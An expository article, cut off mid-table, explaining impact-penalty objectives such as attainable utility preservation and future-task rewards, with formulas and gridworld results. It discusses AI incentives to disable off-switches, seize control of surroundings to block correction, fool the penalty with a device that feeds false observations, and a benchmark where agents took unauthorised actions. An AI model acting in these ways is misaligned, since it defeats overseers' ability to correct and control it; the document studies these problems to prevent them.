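# Defining an AI's objective by reference to hypothetical optimal agents

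## What it means to define an objective by a hypothetical agent

An AI system's objective is the quantity that its designers train or program it to increase. Most objectives score events in the world directly, such as a box reaching the far side of a room or a factory producing more widgets. A smaller group of proposals, many of them from AI safety research, bases the AI's score on what an imagined agent could achieve, or would advise, if placed in the situation the AI has produced. This *hypothetical agent* may be a copy of the AI with a different goal, a human, or a wiser version of that human.

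Much of the interest in such objectives arose because designers cannot list everything an AI might damage. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room and will probably knock over a vase of water in its path. A designer who thinks of the vase in advance can add a penalty for breaking it, but the robot might also damage electrical sockets, walls or other things in the room. Changes like these, which the task does not require, are called *side effects*. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) splits the reward a designer should write into a part about the task and a part about everything else. The second part is easier to get wrong because it has to cover whatever could happen beyond the task.

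A designer who uses a hypothetical agent doesn't need the list. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, argue that a broken vase matters because someone may later want the AI to do something else in the same room, such as putting flowers in the vase. The designer can then leave vases out of the objective and reward the ability to carry out later tasks, which drops when the vase breaks. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, argue that because designers correct a reward function after they see mistakes, the AI should stay able to pursue the corrected goal, whatever it turns out to be. They measured that ability with randomly generated goals and still got cautious, effective behaviour in small gridworlds (test environments laid out like a board game), although the simplest version of their agent failed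 a test with an off-switch.

The same device can be used to make an AI helpful as well as cautious. An assistant that increases what a person can do may be useful without guessing what the person wants. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trace this appeal through several earlier designs in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to language models by training an assistant to write the predictable parts of a text or program and leave the design decisions to the person. Heitzig and Potham (2026) propose the boldest version in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. Their working hypothesis is that an AI with no beliefs about anyone's actual goals could be both safe and useful. They support it with proofs and toy models, and leave the empirical test to a companion paper.

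### States, actions and optimal value

Most of the machine-learning proposals use a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which models an environment as states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor. For example, an MDP can describe a robot in a corridor of numbered cells. The state is the cell where the robot stands. The actions are a step left, a step right, and a *no-op*, which means doing nothing. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action; in this corridor, every step succeeds. The reward is 1 in the goal cell, where the run ends, and 0 everywhere else. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

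A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. "Always step right" is a policy, and so is "always do nothing".

The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward is multiplied for each step of delay. The MIT course notes *Markov Decision Processes* give two reasons for having one. The first is that people usually prefer money now to the same money next week. The second is that we can suppose the process stops with probability 1 − γ at every step, so an agent with γ = 0.99 can expect to run for about 100 steps.

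The *optimal value* of a state, V*(s), is the expected discounted reward of the best policy from that state. If the goal cell is n steps away, the best policy walks straight there and collects a reward of 1, discounted by a factor of γ per step, so V* = γ^n. With γ = 0.99, a goal 10 steps away is worth about 0.904 and a goal 100 steps away about 0.366. A goal that the robot cannot reach is worth 0. V* averages over chance outcomes, so if there is an even chance that a locked door blocks the only route to the goal 10 steps away, the value falls from 0.904 to 0.452.

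A companion quantity, Q*(s, a), is the optimal value after a given first action: the agent takes action a in state s and behaves perfectly from then on. Ten steps from the goal, a step towards it has a Q* of 0.904. Doing nothing wastes one step and gives 0.895. A step in the wrong direction wastes two and gives 0.886. V* is simply the largest of these. In general,

Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) max Q*(s′, a′),

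where R is the immediate reward, T the probability of landing in state s′, the sum runs over all possible next states, and the maximum runs over the next action a′. A program can solve this equation by setting every Q* to zero and recomputing the right-hand side until the numbers stop moving.

Suppose a second machine, while doing its own job, leaves a crate in the corridor, so that the shortest route to the goal grows from 10 steps to 30. The optimal value for an agent at the old starting point falls from 0.904 to 0.740, or to 0 if the crate blocks the corridor permanently. These values can be used to score the second machine because they change even if no agent walks down the corridor. The *attainable utility* of a goal is the optimal value, for that goal, of an agent that starts from a given state. An *auxiliary reward function* is a reward function used only for such measurements, and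 never as the AI's task.

### The general form

Put loosely, every objective of this family has the shape

score of s = task reward in s + λ × (what the hypothetical agent could achieve, or would say, from s),

where s is the state that the real AI brings about and λ sets how heavily the second term weighs. A designer who wants a penalty makes the second term negative. The task reward can also be missing altogether, as it is for the robot that Heitzig and Potham design.

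Many versions compare two situations instead of scoring one. Lindner and colleagues write the general penalty as the specified reward minus λ times the present state's deviation from a *baseline*, the state or course of action against which the AI's effects are measured. The usual baseline is what would have happened under the no-op, but this choice often causes problems. Amodei and colleagues observed that a robot that suddenly stops acting while carrying a heavy box is not being passive. A self-driving car that does nothing on a motorway will probably crash. Some environments have no no-op. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Alex Turner gave the example of an agent that must always move forward through a branching tree, closing off options whichever way it goes.

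Researchers also disagree about what a baseline is for. Lindner and colleagues want it to represent a safe policy, whereas Krakovna and colleagues want it to represent only what happens by default, good or bad, because they use it to remove outcomes that the AI did not cause. The two readings mostly coincide for a cleaning robot but differ for the car, where the default ends in a crash and so is a strange standard for judging a driver.

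Four families of objectives follow this general form. *Attainable utility preservation*, proposed by Turner and colleagues, subtracts a penalty when an action changes how well the AI could pursue a set of auxiliary reward functions, compared with doing nothing. The hypothetical agents are copies of the AI with other goals. *Future-task* objectives give the AI extra reward for leaving the world in a state from which it could still complete an unknown later task. In the fuller version, a second hypothetical agent starts from the baseline state, and the AI gets no extra reward for tasks that agent could not have completed.

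*Empowerment* objectives use the maximum information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry about the states that follow. A person locked in a small room has little empowerment, but would have more with the key. An assistant can try to increase a person's empowerment, while a cautious design might try to keep the AI's own empowerment low. *Ideal-advisor* objectives draw on moral philosophy and use what the hypothetical agent would say. The advisor is an improved version of a person, such as a fully informed one, and what it would want for the actual person defines that person's good.

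In all four cases, the hypothetical agent serves as a measuring device. It need not exist, and its policy need never run. When the current task ends, and occasionally before that, the algorithm of Krakovna and colleagues draws a future goal, simulates an agent pursuing it from the present state, and records the discounted reward before returning to the real task. Turner and colleagues can do without the simulation. After each real step, their simplest program updates its estimate of Q* for every auxiliary reward function at once, using the reward that function would have given for the step plus the discounted estimate of the best value attainable from the next state. The AI can thus estimate how well it could do at dozens of auxiliary goals without pursuing any of them. Gathering the data still requires acting in the world. The agent acted at random for the first 4,000 training episodes,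 which is harmless in a gridworld but would be riskier in a physical setting such as a kitchen.

Any real system also uses an estimate of the ideal quantity. Yang and colleagues note that computing empowerment exactly is infeasible in large environments, so working systems approximate it. The real AI then responds to the approximation, including its errors.

### The blanks a designer must fill

This approach is attractive because it is meant to spare the designer from listing human values, but Lindner and colleagues doubt how far it does. They imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant under a penalty on the total mass of waste. One reaction produces a little waste, mostly toxic, and another produces more waste that is entirely harmless. The penalty favours the toxic reaction, and changing λ doesn't fix this. Measuring attainable utilities is better because the designer can include goals that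 toxic waste would frustrate, but someone has to choose those goals. The approach still helps, since picking a broad range of goals is much easier than writing down what is good. However, every definition of this kind depends on such judgements, whether or not the designer notices making them.

1. The goals. Krakovna and colleagues count every state of the environment as a possible goal and give each the same probability, while Turner and colleagues draw whole reward functions at random. An ability that none of the chosen goals calls on can vanish without any effect on the score.
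2. The body and the actions. Designers already know what their own AI can do, and on AXRP Turner agreed that this was a big part of the reason for measuring the AI's abilities and not a person's, whose possible actions are hard to write down. The substitution has limits. A robot might get through more coffee per minute than its owner.
3. The knowledge. In a textbook MDP the policy reads off the full state, and the best policy fits the true transition probabilities. If the combination of a safe is part of the state, an optimal agent dials it correctly at the first attempt.
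4. The starting point and the horizon. The imagined agent might take over after a single action of the real AI, or only once the task is complete. How far ahead it looks depends on γ: at 0.5, a goal ten steps away is worth about 0.001, so damage to that goal barely registers. Turner and colleagues, who used 0.996 by default, found that low values made ordinary movement costly, because everything then hung on the AI's immediate surroundings.
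5. The capability. Knowledge does not guarantee success. Someone may know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it, as the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* points out. Optimal value ignores that gap. Heitzig and Potham allow for *bounded rationality*, choosing with limited knowledge, time or computing power, by putting a model of fallible human behaviour in place of the optimal policy. Their robot stops adding options to a person's menu once the extra choice costs more in mistakes than it brings in opportunity.
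6. Everyone else's behaviour. What one person can achieve depends on what the others do. Yang and colleagues hold the other people's policies fixed, and acknowledge that real people may adapt.
7. The route into the score. A designer can penalise only losses of ability, or gains as well. Turner and colleagues penalise both, because an AI that dodges a shutdown has gained ability by doing so. The weight λ needs care too: Lindner and colleagues warn that a designer who lowers it step by step may pass straight from an AI that does nothing to one that is unsafe.

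## Penalising changes in what the AI itself could achieve

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalises the AI for every change in how well it could pursue its auxiliary goals, compared with doing nothing for a step.

In symbols, Turner and colleagues define the penalty for action a in state s as

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q*_i(s, a) − Q*_i(s, no-op)|,

where the sum runs over the auxiliary reward functions and Q*_i is the optimal value for the i-th of them. The bars mark an absolute value, so gains and losses both add to the penalty.

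The size of this number depends on arbitrary units. Doubling all the auxiliary rewards changes no best policy, but it doubles every Q* and with it the penalty. Turner and colleagues therefore divide by

Scale(s) = Σ Q*_i(s, no-op),

the total that the AI could achieve across the auxiliary functions if it did nothing for a step. The AI's full objective is then

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s),

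where R is the task reward. They suggest reading λ, loosely, as the designer's estimate of how badly R may be wrong.

Adding 1 to every auxiliary reward also leaves the best policies unchanged. It does not affect the unscaled penalty, because both Q-values rise equally, but it does increase the scale. In a task with no end and γ = 0.996, the scale rises by 250 for each auxiliary function, and the scaled penalty shrinks to almost nothing. The paper's alternative, dividing by the penalty for some mild action, removes this problem. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the post in which Turner first set out the idea, used making a single paperclip as the mild action, so that a designer could set the AI's budget as a multiple of that action's impact.

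### One action, worked through

Suppose a robot has two auxiliary reward functions, with γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.67. One gives 1 for reaching a charger 10 steps away, and the other gives 1 for reaching a shelf 20 steps away, at the back of a storeroom. If the robot does nothing, both trips start a step late, so the values are 0.99^11 ≈ 0.895 and 0.99^21 ≈ 0.810. The scale is their sum, 1.705.

Now suppose the quickest way to the robot's actual goal is to shove a crate forward. The shove brings the charger one step nearer but permanently wedges the crate in the storeroom door. The table compares the shove with an ordinary step and with unlocking a side door, which leaves the shelf only 5 steps away.

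| Action | Charger (Q*) | Shelf (Q*) | Penalty | λ × Penalty / Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-op | 0.895 | 0.810 | 0 | 0 |
| Shove the crate | 0.904 | 0 | 0.819 | 0.322 |
| Ordinary step towards the charger, away from the shelf | 0.904 | 0.802 | 0.017 | 0.007 |
| Unlock the side door | 0.895 | 0.941 | 0.132 | 0.052 |

Shoving the crate incurs as large a penalty as 48 ordinary steps, so the robot has good reason to walk round it. No one had to specify that blocked doors are bad. Unlocking the side door also incurs a penalty, although most people would call it an improvement.

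The program learns the Q* values by moving each estimate Q_i(s, a), after each step, a fraction α of the way towards R_i(s, a) + γ max Q_i(s′, a′). It does the same for R_AUP, whose penalty it computes from the current estimates, so early in training the reward the AI is learning to maximise is still changing. Turner and colleagues prove that this process converges in any finite MDP, given standard conditions on exploration and on α. Once the auxiliary estimates converge, so do the penalty and the scale, then R_AUP, and finally the values the AI uses to choose its actions.

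### Why λ above 1 stops the AI from finishing

In the 2019 experiments, a run ends when the agent reaches its goal. The agent can then achieve nothing more, so all the auxiliary values drop to zero. This makes the ratio of the penalty to the scale 1, so the reward for reaching the goal is 1 − λ, or 0.33 at λ = 0.67. If λ is above 1, this reward is negative, while doing nothing incurs no penalty, so the agent never ends the run by reaching the goal.

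The threshold for λ is 1 only because the reward for the task is 1. If the reward were 10, the agent would keep reaching the goal until λ passed 10. Oddly, the penalty for finishing the task (0.67) is also larger than the penalty for wedging the crate (0.322). The formula treats the end of a run as if it destroyed everything the agent could ever have done, which limits how high λ can be set for reasons that have little to do with safety.

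### Why protect abilities that nobody has asked for

Turner and colleagues treat writing a reward function as a repeated game, because designers keep correcting it. A good AI keeps its total *regret* low across the game. Regret is the reward, measured by the correct objective, that the AI loses by pursuing the wrong one. A factory robot that goes to the wrong place wastes a little of its owners' time, but one that breaks an expensive machine also reduces the reward it can earn in every later round in which someone wants widgets.

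The designers don't know the correct objective, so they can't put it into the auxiliary set. The method therefore assumes that actions which change the AI's ability to achieve one objective tend to change its ability to achieve others. For example, going for a hike makes it harder to reach the airport quickly, and spilling paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor. If this holds widely enough, protecting the AI's ability to achieve a few arbitrary objectives also protects its ability to achieve the correct one.

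*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) turns this into a game in which the AI learns its true objective only after a delay. The best strategy until then is to stay able to complete a wide range of plausible objectives. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, the dissertation that collects this work, gives a formula for the case where the true objective arrives with the same probability p at every step. Until it arrives, the AI should maximise

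average reward in s − p/(1 − p) × (average V* in the baseline state − average V* in s),

where the averages run over the plausible objectives. So λ gets a meaning beyond the designer's general unease. If a correction has a 1% chance of arriving at each step, the weight is about 0.01. If the chance is 50%, the weight is 1, because the AI will probably be working on the corrected objective very soon and its position at that moment is most of what counts.

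This formula has no absolute value bars, so an AI that follows it scores higher for becoming more able than the baseline. Wanting to do well at a corrected goal gives a reason to penalise losses of ability, but no reason to penalise gains.

### Why gains cost as much as losses

The argument for penalising gains is that designers must stay able to correct the AI. Turner and colleagues point out that this holds however well the AI would carry out the correction afterwards. Suppose the AI predicts that someone will switch it off if it does nothing. Hiding in the factory would keep its auxiliary goals within reach, so penalising only losses would not deter it from hiding. Penalising the absolute value of the change gives the AI a large penalty both for avoiding an expected shutdown and for shutting itself down when no one has asked it to.

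*Towards a New Impact Measure* argues more broadly that some actions use up resources, which lowers the AI's ability to do other things, while others gather resources or improve the AI, which raises its ability to do nearly anything. Turning the planet into paperclips would involve a lot of both. The post also proves that an AI cannot change how well it could pursue its own goal without changing how well it could pursue some other goal. However, that other goal could be any computable one, so a designer's set of 30 auxiliary functions may not include it.

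According to the post, a clever AI might also evade the penalty. It could build a device that detects which goal it is pursuing and shows it whatever observations keep the auxiliary scores steady. This works because the post defines goals over what the AI observes. As a defence, the post suggests penalising any action that doesn't advance the AI's main goal more than doing nothing would, since building such a device is not normally a step towards making paperclips. This defence is a conjecture, which the post doesn't test.

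There is little experimental support for using the absolute value. In the 2019 tests, a version that penalised only losses failed in just one environment, the one with an off-switch. For the dissertation, Turner later tried a version that removes the absolute value and subtracts the net change from the reward, so that gains in ability lower the reward and losses raise it. Even so, the AI learned the same policies as standard AUP, so those tests did not distinguish between the two formulas.

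The penalty also gives the AI a reason not to acquire abilities that its owners would welcome, as with the side door. It discourages large projects that a designer might want the AI to take on, such as building a new factory, because they would change what the AI could achieve.

### The gridworld experiments of 2019

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small environments, each built around one mistake.

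- Options: the agent can push a crate into a corner from which it can't get it out.
- Damage: a person paces back and forth across the route, and the agent can bump into them.
- Correction: the agent will be off after two steps unless it disables an off-switch.
- Offset: the agent earns its reward by saving a vase from the end of a conveyor belt, and can then put the vase back on the belt to break after all.
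- Interference: a pallet is moving towards a person, and the agent can get in its way when it should leave it alone.

For each trial, the researchers drew 30 auxiliary reward functions at random, each of which gave every state a number between 0 and 1. Training ran for 6,000 episodes of at most 20 steps, with γ = 0.996 and λ = 0.67. In the last 2,000 episodes, after the random phase, the agent followed its own estimates but still made a random move one time in five. The researchers gave 1 point for completing the task and subtracted 2 for making the mistake, but the agent never saw this deduction.

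The full version of AUP also plans nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the environment. The researchers changed one part at a time to find out which mattered. They also ran relative reachability, an earlier method that penalises only lost access to states.

| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
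| Full AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP without planning | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, compared with never having acted | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

Every version with a penalty passed Options and Damage, so any of the penalties was enough to keep the agent from pushing a crate into a corner. Results in the other three environments differed, mostly because of what each agent compares its action with. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five environments too if it used their baseline and absolute value. By their account, then, their agent's success in all five is evidence more for those two choices than for the use of random goals.

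Surprisingly, five random goals were enough in the experiments. If an agent's abilities to achieve different goals did not rise and fall together, a designer would have to draw an enormous number of random goals before one happened to resemble "don't have side effects". The paper presents this result as support for the idea that optimal values are correlated across goals.

That is fair, but the environments made it easy. They have only dozens of states, and each random function assigns a reward to every one. Wedging the crate in a corner puts a large share of those states out of reach, so it changes how much reward the AI could obtain under almost any such function. A person's goals are not spread evenly over everything that could happen, and a kitchen has far more states than any random function could usefully cover.

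Performance also depended on λ and γ. In Options, the agent still caused the side effects when λ was small. A γ of about 0.996 worked best, and values closer to 1 did worse because the agent needed more experience to learn the auxiliary values.

### One learned reward in SafeLife

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) extended AUP to SafeLife, a set of games with billions of possible states. SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, where each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. The player walks through the grid. Cells next to the player cannot come to life or die, so just approaching a moving pattern can destroy it.

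The tasks were to build grey cells in marked areas or to remove red ones. Green cells were the equivalent of the vase. The task reward did not depend on them, and the researchers measured side effects by how much the final arrangement of green cells differed from what it would have been without the player. Disturbing one green pattern added about 4 points to this measure.

Giving each state its own random reward is impractical at this size, because an agent would almost never see the same state twice. The team instead used a single auxiliary reward produced by a network. First, the agent acted at random for 100,000 steps, and an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and rebuild it, reduced each observed screen to one number, which served as the auxiliary reward. A second network then trained for a million steps to estimate Q-values for that reward. Finally, the agent trained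 on the real task for 3.9 million steps, while λ rose steadily from 0.001 to 0.1, because an agent that starts with the full penalty tends to learn to stand still before it learns anything useful. The team also changed the formula slightly, dividing by the number of auxiliary functions instead of by the scale.

The comparison was with PPO, a standard training method, running on the task reward alone.

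On the easiest building task, AUP caused 27.8% as many side effects as PPO and learned to score at least as well. On the hardest, where some cells appear at random, it caused 39% as many side effects and earned 11% more reward. The results were weaker on the other two tasks. On the removal task, AUP cut side effects by only a quarter. On a building task crowded with green cells, it caused 63% as many side effects as PPO, earned less reward and took about 780 steps per episode, compared with PPO's 472.

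A cruder agent, penalised for every cell that differed from its starting value, caused fewer side effects than AUP on both of those weaker tasks. On the hardest task, however, it wandered about and usually earned no reward. AUP left its agent freer to act, for example to push crates about and put them back later, because it penalises reversible changes only lightly. Turner and colleagues prove a bound for this: if the agent can certainly get from one state to another and back, in at most k steps each way, then the optimal value for any auxiliary reward between 0 and 1 differs between the two states by at most (1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ). With SafeLife's γ of 0.97, a change that the agent can undo in five steps therefore shifts a value by at most 4.7, out of a possible 33.

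The exact percentages are unreliable. When the team varied the settings on the easiest task, their default version caused just over half of PPO's side effects rather than 27.8%, and their data suggest that results depend on which levels the generator produces. In the main comparison, the agents also played the same eight levels they had trained on. With λ at 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

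The formula still contains Q*, the value of perfect play, which nobody can compute for a game this large. The team replaced it with the second network, which they froze after its million steps. They had built that network with PPO, whose value estimates describe the policy being trained, not the best possible one. The penalty therefore measured changes in what a moderately skilled player could achieve, as estimated by a network that could be wrong. It misses the loss when an action destroys an opportunity that only a better player could have used. It also penalises the agent for damage it didn't do if the network's estimate for a harmless state is off.

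Some results fit this worry. When the team let the autoencoder keep more than one number per screen, the auxiliary rewards became harder to learn and side effects generally rose. Four or eight auxiliary rewards also did worse than one, whereas in the gridworlds more had been better. Turner and colleagues could not firmly explain why one reward was enough in a much larger world. They also note that the method shapes only the finished policy, so an agent can still make damaging mistakes while it trains.

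### Versions from 2025 and 2026

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates well how a penalty on impact can block a rescue. Its gridworld is based on a Chinese story in which the boy Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent's task is to reach a goal cell, and vats stand in its way. The agent's penalty uses random auxiliary rewards and the usual comparison with doing nothing, but it counts only losses.

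With an empty vat on the short route, an agent without the penalty left 4% of the vats intact, and an agent with it left 99.5%. When Tong and colleagues put a person in the vat, the agent without the penalty freed them 98.7% of the time, but only because it broke the vat on its way to the goal. The penalty cut this to 0.3%. To make the agent rescue the person, the researchers added a second term that applies the same Q-values from the trapped person's position and rewards the agent for improving them. The agent could estimate how bad it is to be in a vat because it had climbed into some during training and got stuck. With both terms, it saved the person 99.8% of the time and still left 99.2% of empty vats intact.

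Their learning rule would need changing outside a gridworld. It replaces an old Q-value only when the new estimate is higher, so Q-values can never fall. That is harmless when each action always has the same result. When results depend on chance, the table would come to record the luckiest outcome the agent has met, and the hypothetical agent would be one that is always lucky.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes AUP one of five objectives for an AI that must accept correction. In order of priority, they are deferring to the human, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, having a low impact (the AUP term) and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that no amount of task reward can make up for violating a higher objective. This addresses one weakness of the original AUP formula, in which a sufficiently valuable task outweighs the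 penalty at any fixed λ.

The AI in Nayebi's model doesn't see the full state of the world, so the penalty compares the expected value of each auxiliary quantity, under the AI's beliefs, before and after the action. In the single-step version, these quantities are simple facts about the state, such as whether the power supply is intact, and don't depend on what an imagined agent would plan. The penalty can miss changes, though, because it averages over the AI's beliefs. Suppose the AI thinks there is an even chance that the power is on, and flips the switch without looking. The expected value is one half both before and after, so the penalty is zero, even though the AI has certainly changed whether the power is on and may have cut it.

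In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), Overman and Bayati kept the form of the penalty but replaced the optimal values with scores from actual evaluators.

The problem that AUP was meant to solve persists. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading language models on 201 email, calendar and ticketing tasks. The models did something the user had not authorised in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate was 38.8% when the request was ambiguous.

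AUP in its original form would probably catch few of these. An assistant that emails a confidential file to the wrong person can still do almost everything it could before. Its attainable utilities barely change, so the penalty would be close to zero unless the designer had included an auxiliary goal that depends on the file staying secret.

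## Rewarding the ability to do unknown future tasks

A family of objectives closely related to AUP uses states of the environment as goals, in place of random reward functions.

The simplest version has a single goal, the state in which the AI started. It comes from research on robots that learn by trial and error and might break something. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) counted a policy as safe if, whenever someone stopped it, a return policy could get back to the starting state with at least a chosen probability. For example, a model helicopter that is learning to fly must always be able to land undamaged. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained the return policy alongside the main one. Before each action, their program checks the return policy's Q-value for that action, and if the value is below a threshold, the return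 policy takes over. In a small gridworld, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78%.

A *reversibility reward* makes this test part of the objective by rewarding the AI for being able to return to its starting state. This works for tasks that need no permanent changes. Krakovna and colleagues give making an omelette as a case where it fails. Once the AI has cracked the first egg, it can't return to the starting state and the reward is zero, so setting the kitchen on fire doesn't reduce the reward further. A strict rule against irreversible actions would also fail, because it would forbid making the omelette.

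### Counting the states that an action puts out of reach

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed comparing access to every state, not just the first one. Suppose an optimal agent needs n steps to reach some goal state from where the AI has left things, and n′ steps from the baseline state. Its values are γ^n and γ^n′, or 0 if it can never get there. The penalty for that goal is

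max(0, γ^n′ − γ^n),

and the *relative reachability* penalty is the average over all states.

The paper's smallest example has two vases, each of which the AI can break, so there are four possible states. The table shows the calculation for an AI that breaks the first vase, with γ = 0.99 and both vases intact in the baseline.

| Goal state | Value from the baseline (γ^n′) | Value after the break (γ^n) | Loss |
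|---|---|---|---|
| Both intact | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only the first broken | 0.99 | 1 | 0 |
| Only the second broken | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Both broken | 0.980 | 0.99 | 0 |

The average loss is 0.498 if the AI breaks one vase and 0.745 if it breaks both, so the AI still has a reason to spare the second vase after breaking the first. A penalty based on reversibility is 1 whether the AI breaks one vase or both.

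In two rows the AI has moved closer to the goal, and the formula ignores the gain, so an AI can unlock a side door without a penalty. However, as with the version of AUP that counted only losses, the AI may also disable an off-switch. Krakovna and colleagues found this when they compared it with an AI that had done nothing from the start.

### Deriving a reward from the next task

Krakovna said on the AXRP podcast that relative reachability was somewhat ad hoc, a formula that seemed to capture impact. The 2020 paper instead derives its reward from the later task that might need the vase.

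The derivation treats the 1 − γ chance of stopping at each step as the chance that the current task ends and a new one begins, from exactly the state the AI has left. Since nobody knows what the new task will be, the algorithm draws a goal state i from a distribution F. Reaching the goal earns 1 and everything else earns 0, so an optimal agent's value from state s is

V*_i(s) = E[γ^N_i(s)],

where N_i(s) is the number of steps the agent needs and E is the average over chance outcomes. Averaging over goals gives the *future-task reward*:

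r_future(s) = β × D(s) × Σ F(i) V*_i(s).

D(s) is 1 if the current task ends in s and 1 − γ otherwise. The weight β sets how much future tasks matter. Krakovna and colleagues used the largest β at which the agent still completed its current task.

D keeps the AI from gaining by finishing early or late. An AI that stays in s forever receives (1 − γ)(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 1 times the average value, the same as it would for ending its task there. Finishing therefore carries no penalty of its own, whereas it did in the 2019 AUP experiments.

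If every state is equally likely, the average value in the two-vase example is 0.990 when both vases are intact and 0.498 after one breaks. If F instead puts all its probability on the starting state, the formula becomes the reversibility reward.

### Why this reward makes the AI interfere

The future-task reward drops whenever a goal becomes unreachable, no matter who caused it. If a person eats a sandwich, no later task can involve that sandwich, so the AI gets more reward by taking it away before the person can eat it.

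Krakovna and colleagues make this precise by setting the task reward to zero. The AI has an *interference incentive* if some policy then earns more reward from the initial state than the baseline policy does. An AI with no task should have no reason to depart from the baseline.

A world with two states shows the problem. In x0 a meal is on the plate, and in x1 someone has eaten it. Under the baseline policy, the person eats the meal at the next step. The AI can keep the world in x0 by stopping them, but the world can't return from x1 to x0.

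From x0, an optimal agent has a value of 1 for the goal x0 and γ for the goal x1, which is one step away. From x1, it has a value of 0 for x0 and 1 for x1. Both policies start in x0 and earn the same there, so only the later rewards differ:

- letting the person eat earns γβF(x1);
- stopping them earns γβ(F(x0) + γF(x1)).

Stopping them is better whenever F(x0) > (1 − γ)F(x1). With equal probabilities and γ = 0.99, stopping them earns 0.985β, while not stopping them earns 0.495β. To remove the incentive to stop them by changing only F, the designer would have to make the eaten meal at least 100 times as likely a goal as the uneaten one.

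The same incentive could be dangerous in a more capable AI. Krakovna wrote in a note added to the AXRP interview that such an AI might take control of its surroundings to keep them stable and to stop people from closing off options. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* similarly warns that an AI that maximises its own ability to pursue later goals may prevent its designers from correcting it.

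### The second hypothetical agent

The repair is to reward the AI only for goals that would have been achievable anyway. The algorithm runs the baseline policy from the beginning of the task for as many steps as the real AI has taken, and places a second hypothetical agent in the resulting state. Both hypothetical agents then pursue the same goal. If one arrives first, it waits, and the AI earns the reward only when both are there. The value of a goal becomes

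E[γ^max(N, N′)],

where N and N′ are the numbers of steps the two agents need. In a deterministic environment, where each action always has the same result, this is simply the smaller of γ^n and γ^n′.

In the meal example, the second agent starts from x1 and can never reach x0, so the AI earns nothing for keeping x0 reachable. For the goal x1, an AI that let the person eat gets 1, while one that stopped them gets γ because it is a step behind. The totals are now 0.495β for letting the person eat and 0.490β for stopping them, so the AI earns slightly more for the right action.

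The most the AI can earn for a goal is γ^n′, and it falls short of that by γ^n′ − min(γ^n, γ^n′) = max(0, γ^n′ − γ^n), which is the earlier penalty. The repaired reward therefore creates the same incentives as relative reachability in deterministic environments.

Krakovna and colleagues prove that it creates no interference incentive in these environments. The larger of N and N′ is never less than N′, so no policy can earn more than γ^N′ for any goal at any step. An AI that follows the baseline policy is always in the same state as the second agent, so it earns exactly γ^N′. Without a task reward, no other policy can beat the baseline policy, whatever the distribution F.

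The theorem covers only an AI without a task. An AI with a task must leave the baseline, and the theorem does not establish which route it will prefer. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised this with Krakovna, who agreed that the definition of interference was not final.

The proof also fails when chance plays a part. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The AI should leave the person alone in those cases and should not break the vase itself in the other 90%. But the algorithm draws the chance events for the second agent separately. If the AI does nothing, the vase has a 90% chance of surviving in each agent's world, so both agents can reach a goal that needs the vase only 81% of the time. Guarding the vase raises this to 90%, so the AI again has an incentive to interfere.

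As a remedy, they suggest fixing the random seed, the number a simulator uses to generate randomness, so that the same chance events occur in both worlds. Guarding the vase and doing nothing would then both score 90%. The physical world has no seed to fix, and they leave open how to make the comparison there.

### Results in the gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested the reward in four kinds of gridworld.

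- Sushi: a conveyor belt carries a dish to a person who will eat it. The agent interferes if it pushes the dish off the belt on the way to its goal.
- Vase: a vase stands on the shortest path to the goal.
- Box: this is the crate puzzle called Options in the AUP tests. Pushing the box to the right takes longer than wedging it in the corner but leaves it movable. The starting state is lost either way, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box.
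- Soko-coin: the agent must collect two or three coins, with as many boxes in its way. Coins vanish when the agent takes them, so the task itself is irreversible. The side effect is pushing a box to where the agent cannot get it back.

The table gives the average number of interferences (in Sushi) or side effects (elsewhere) per episode at the end of training.

| Added reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Soko-coin, 2 boxes | Soko-coin, 3 boxes |
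|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
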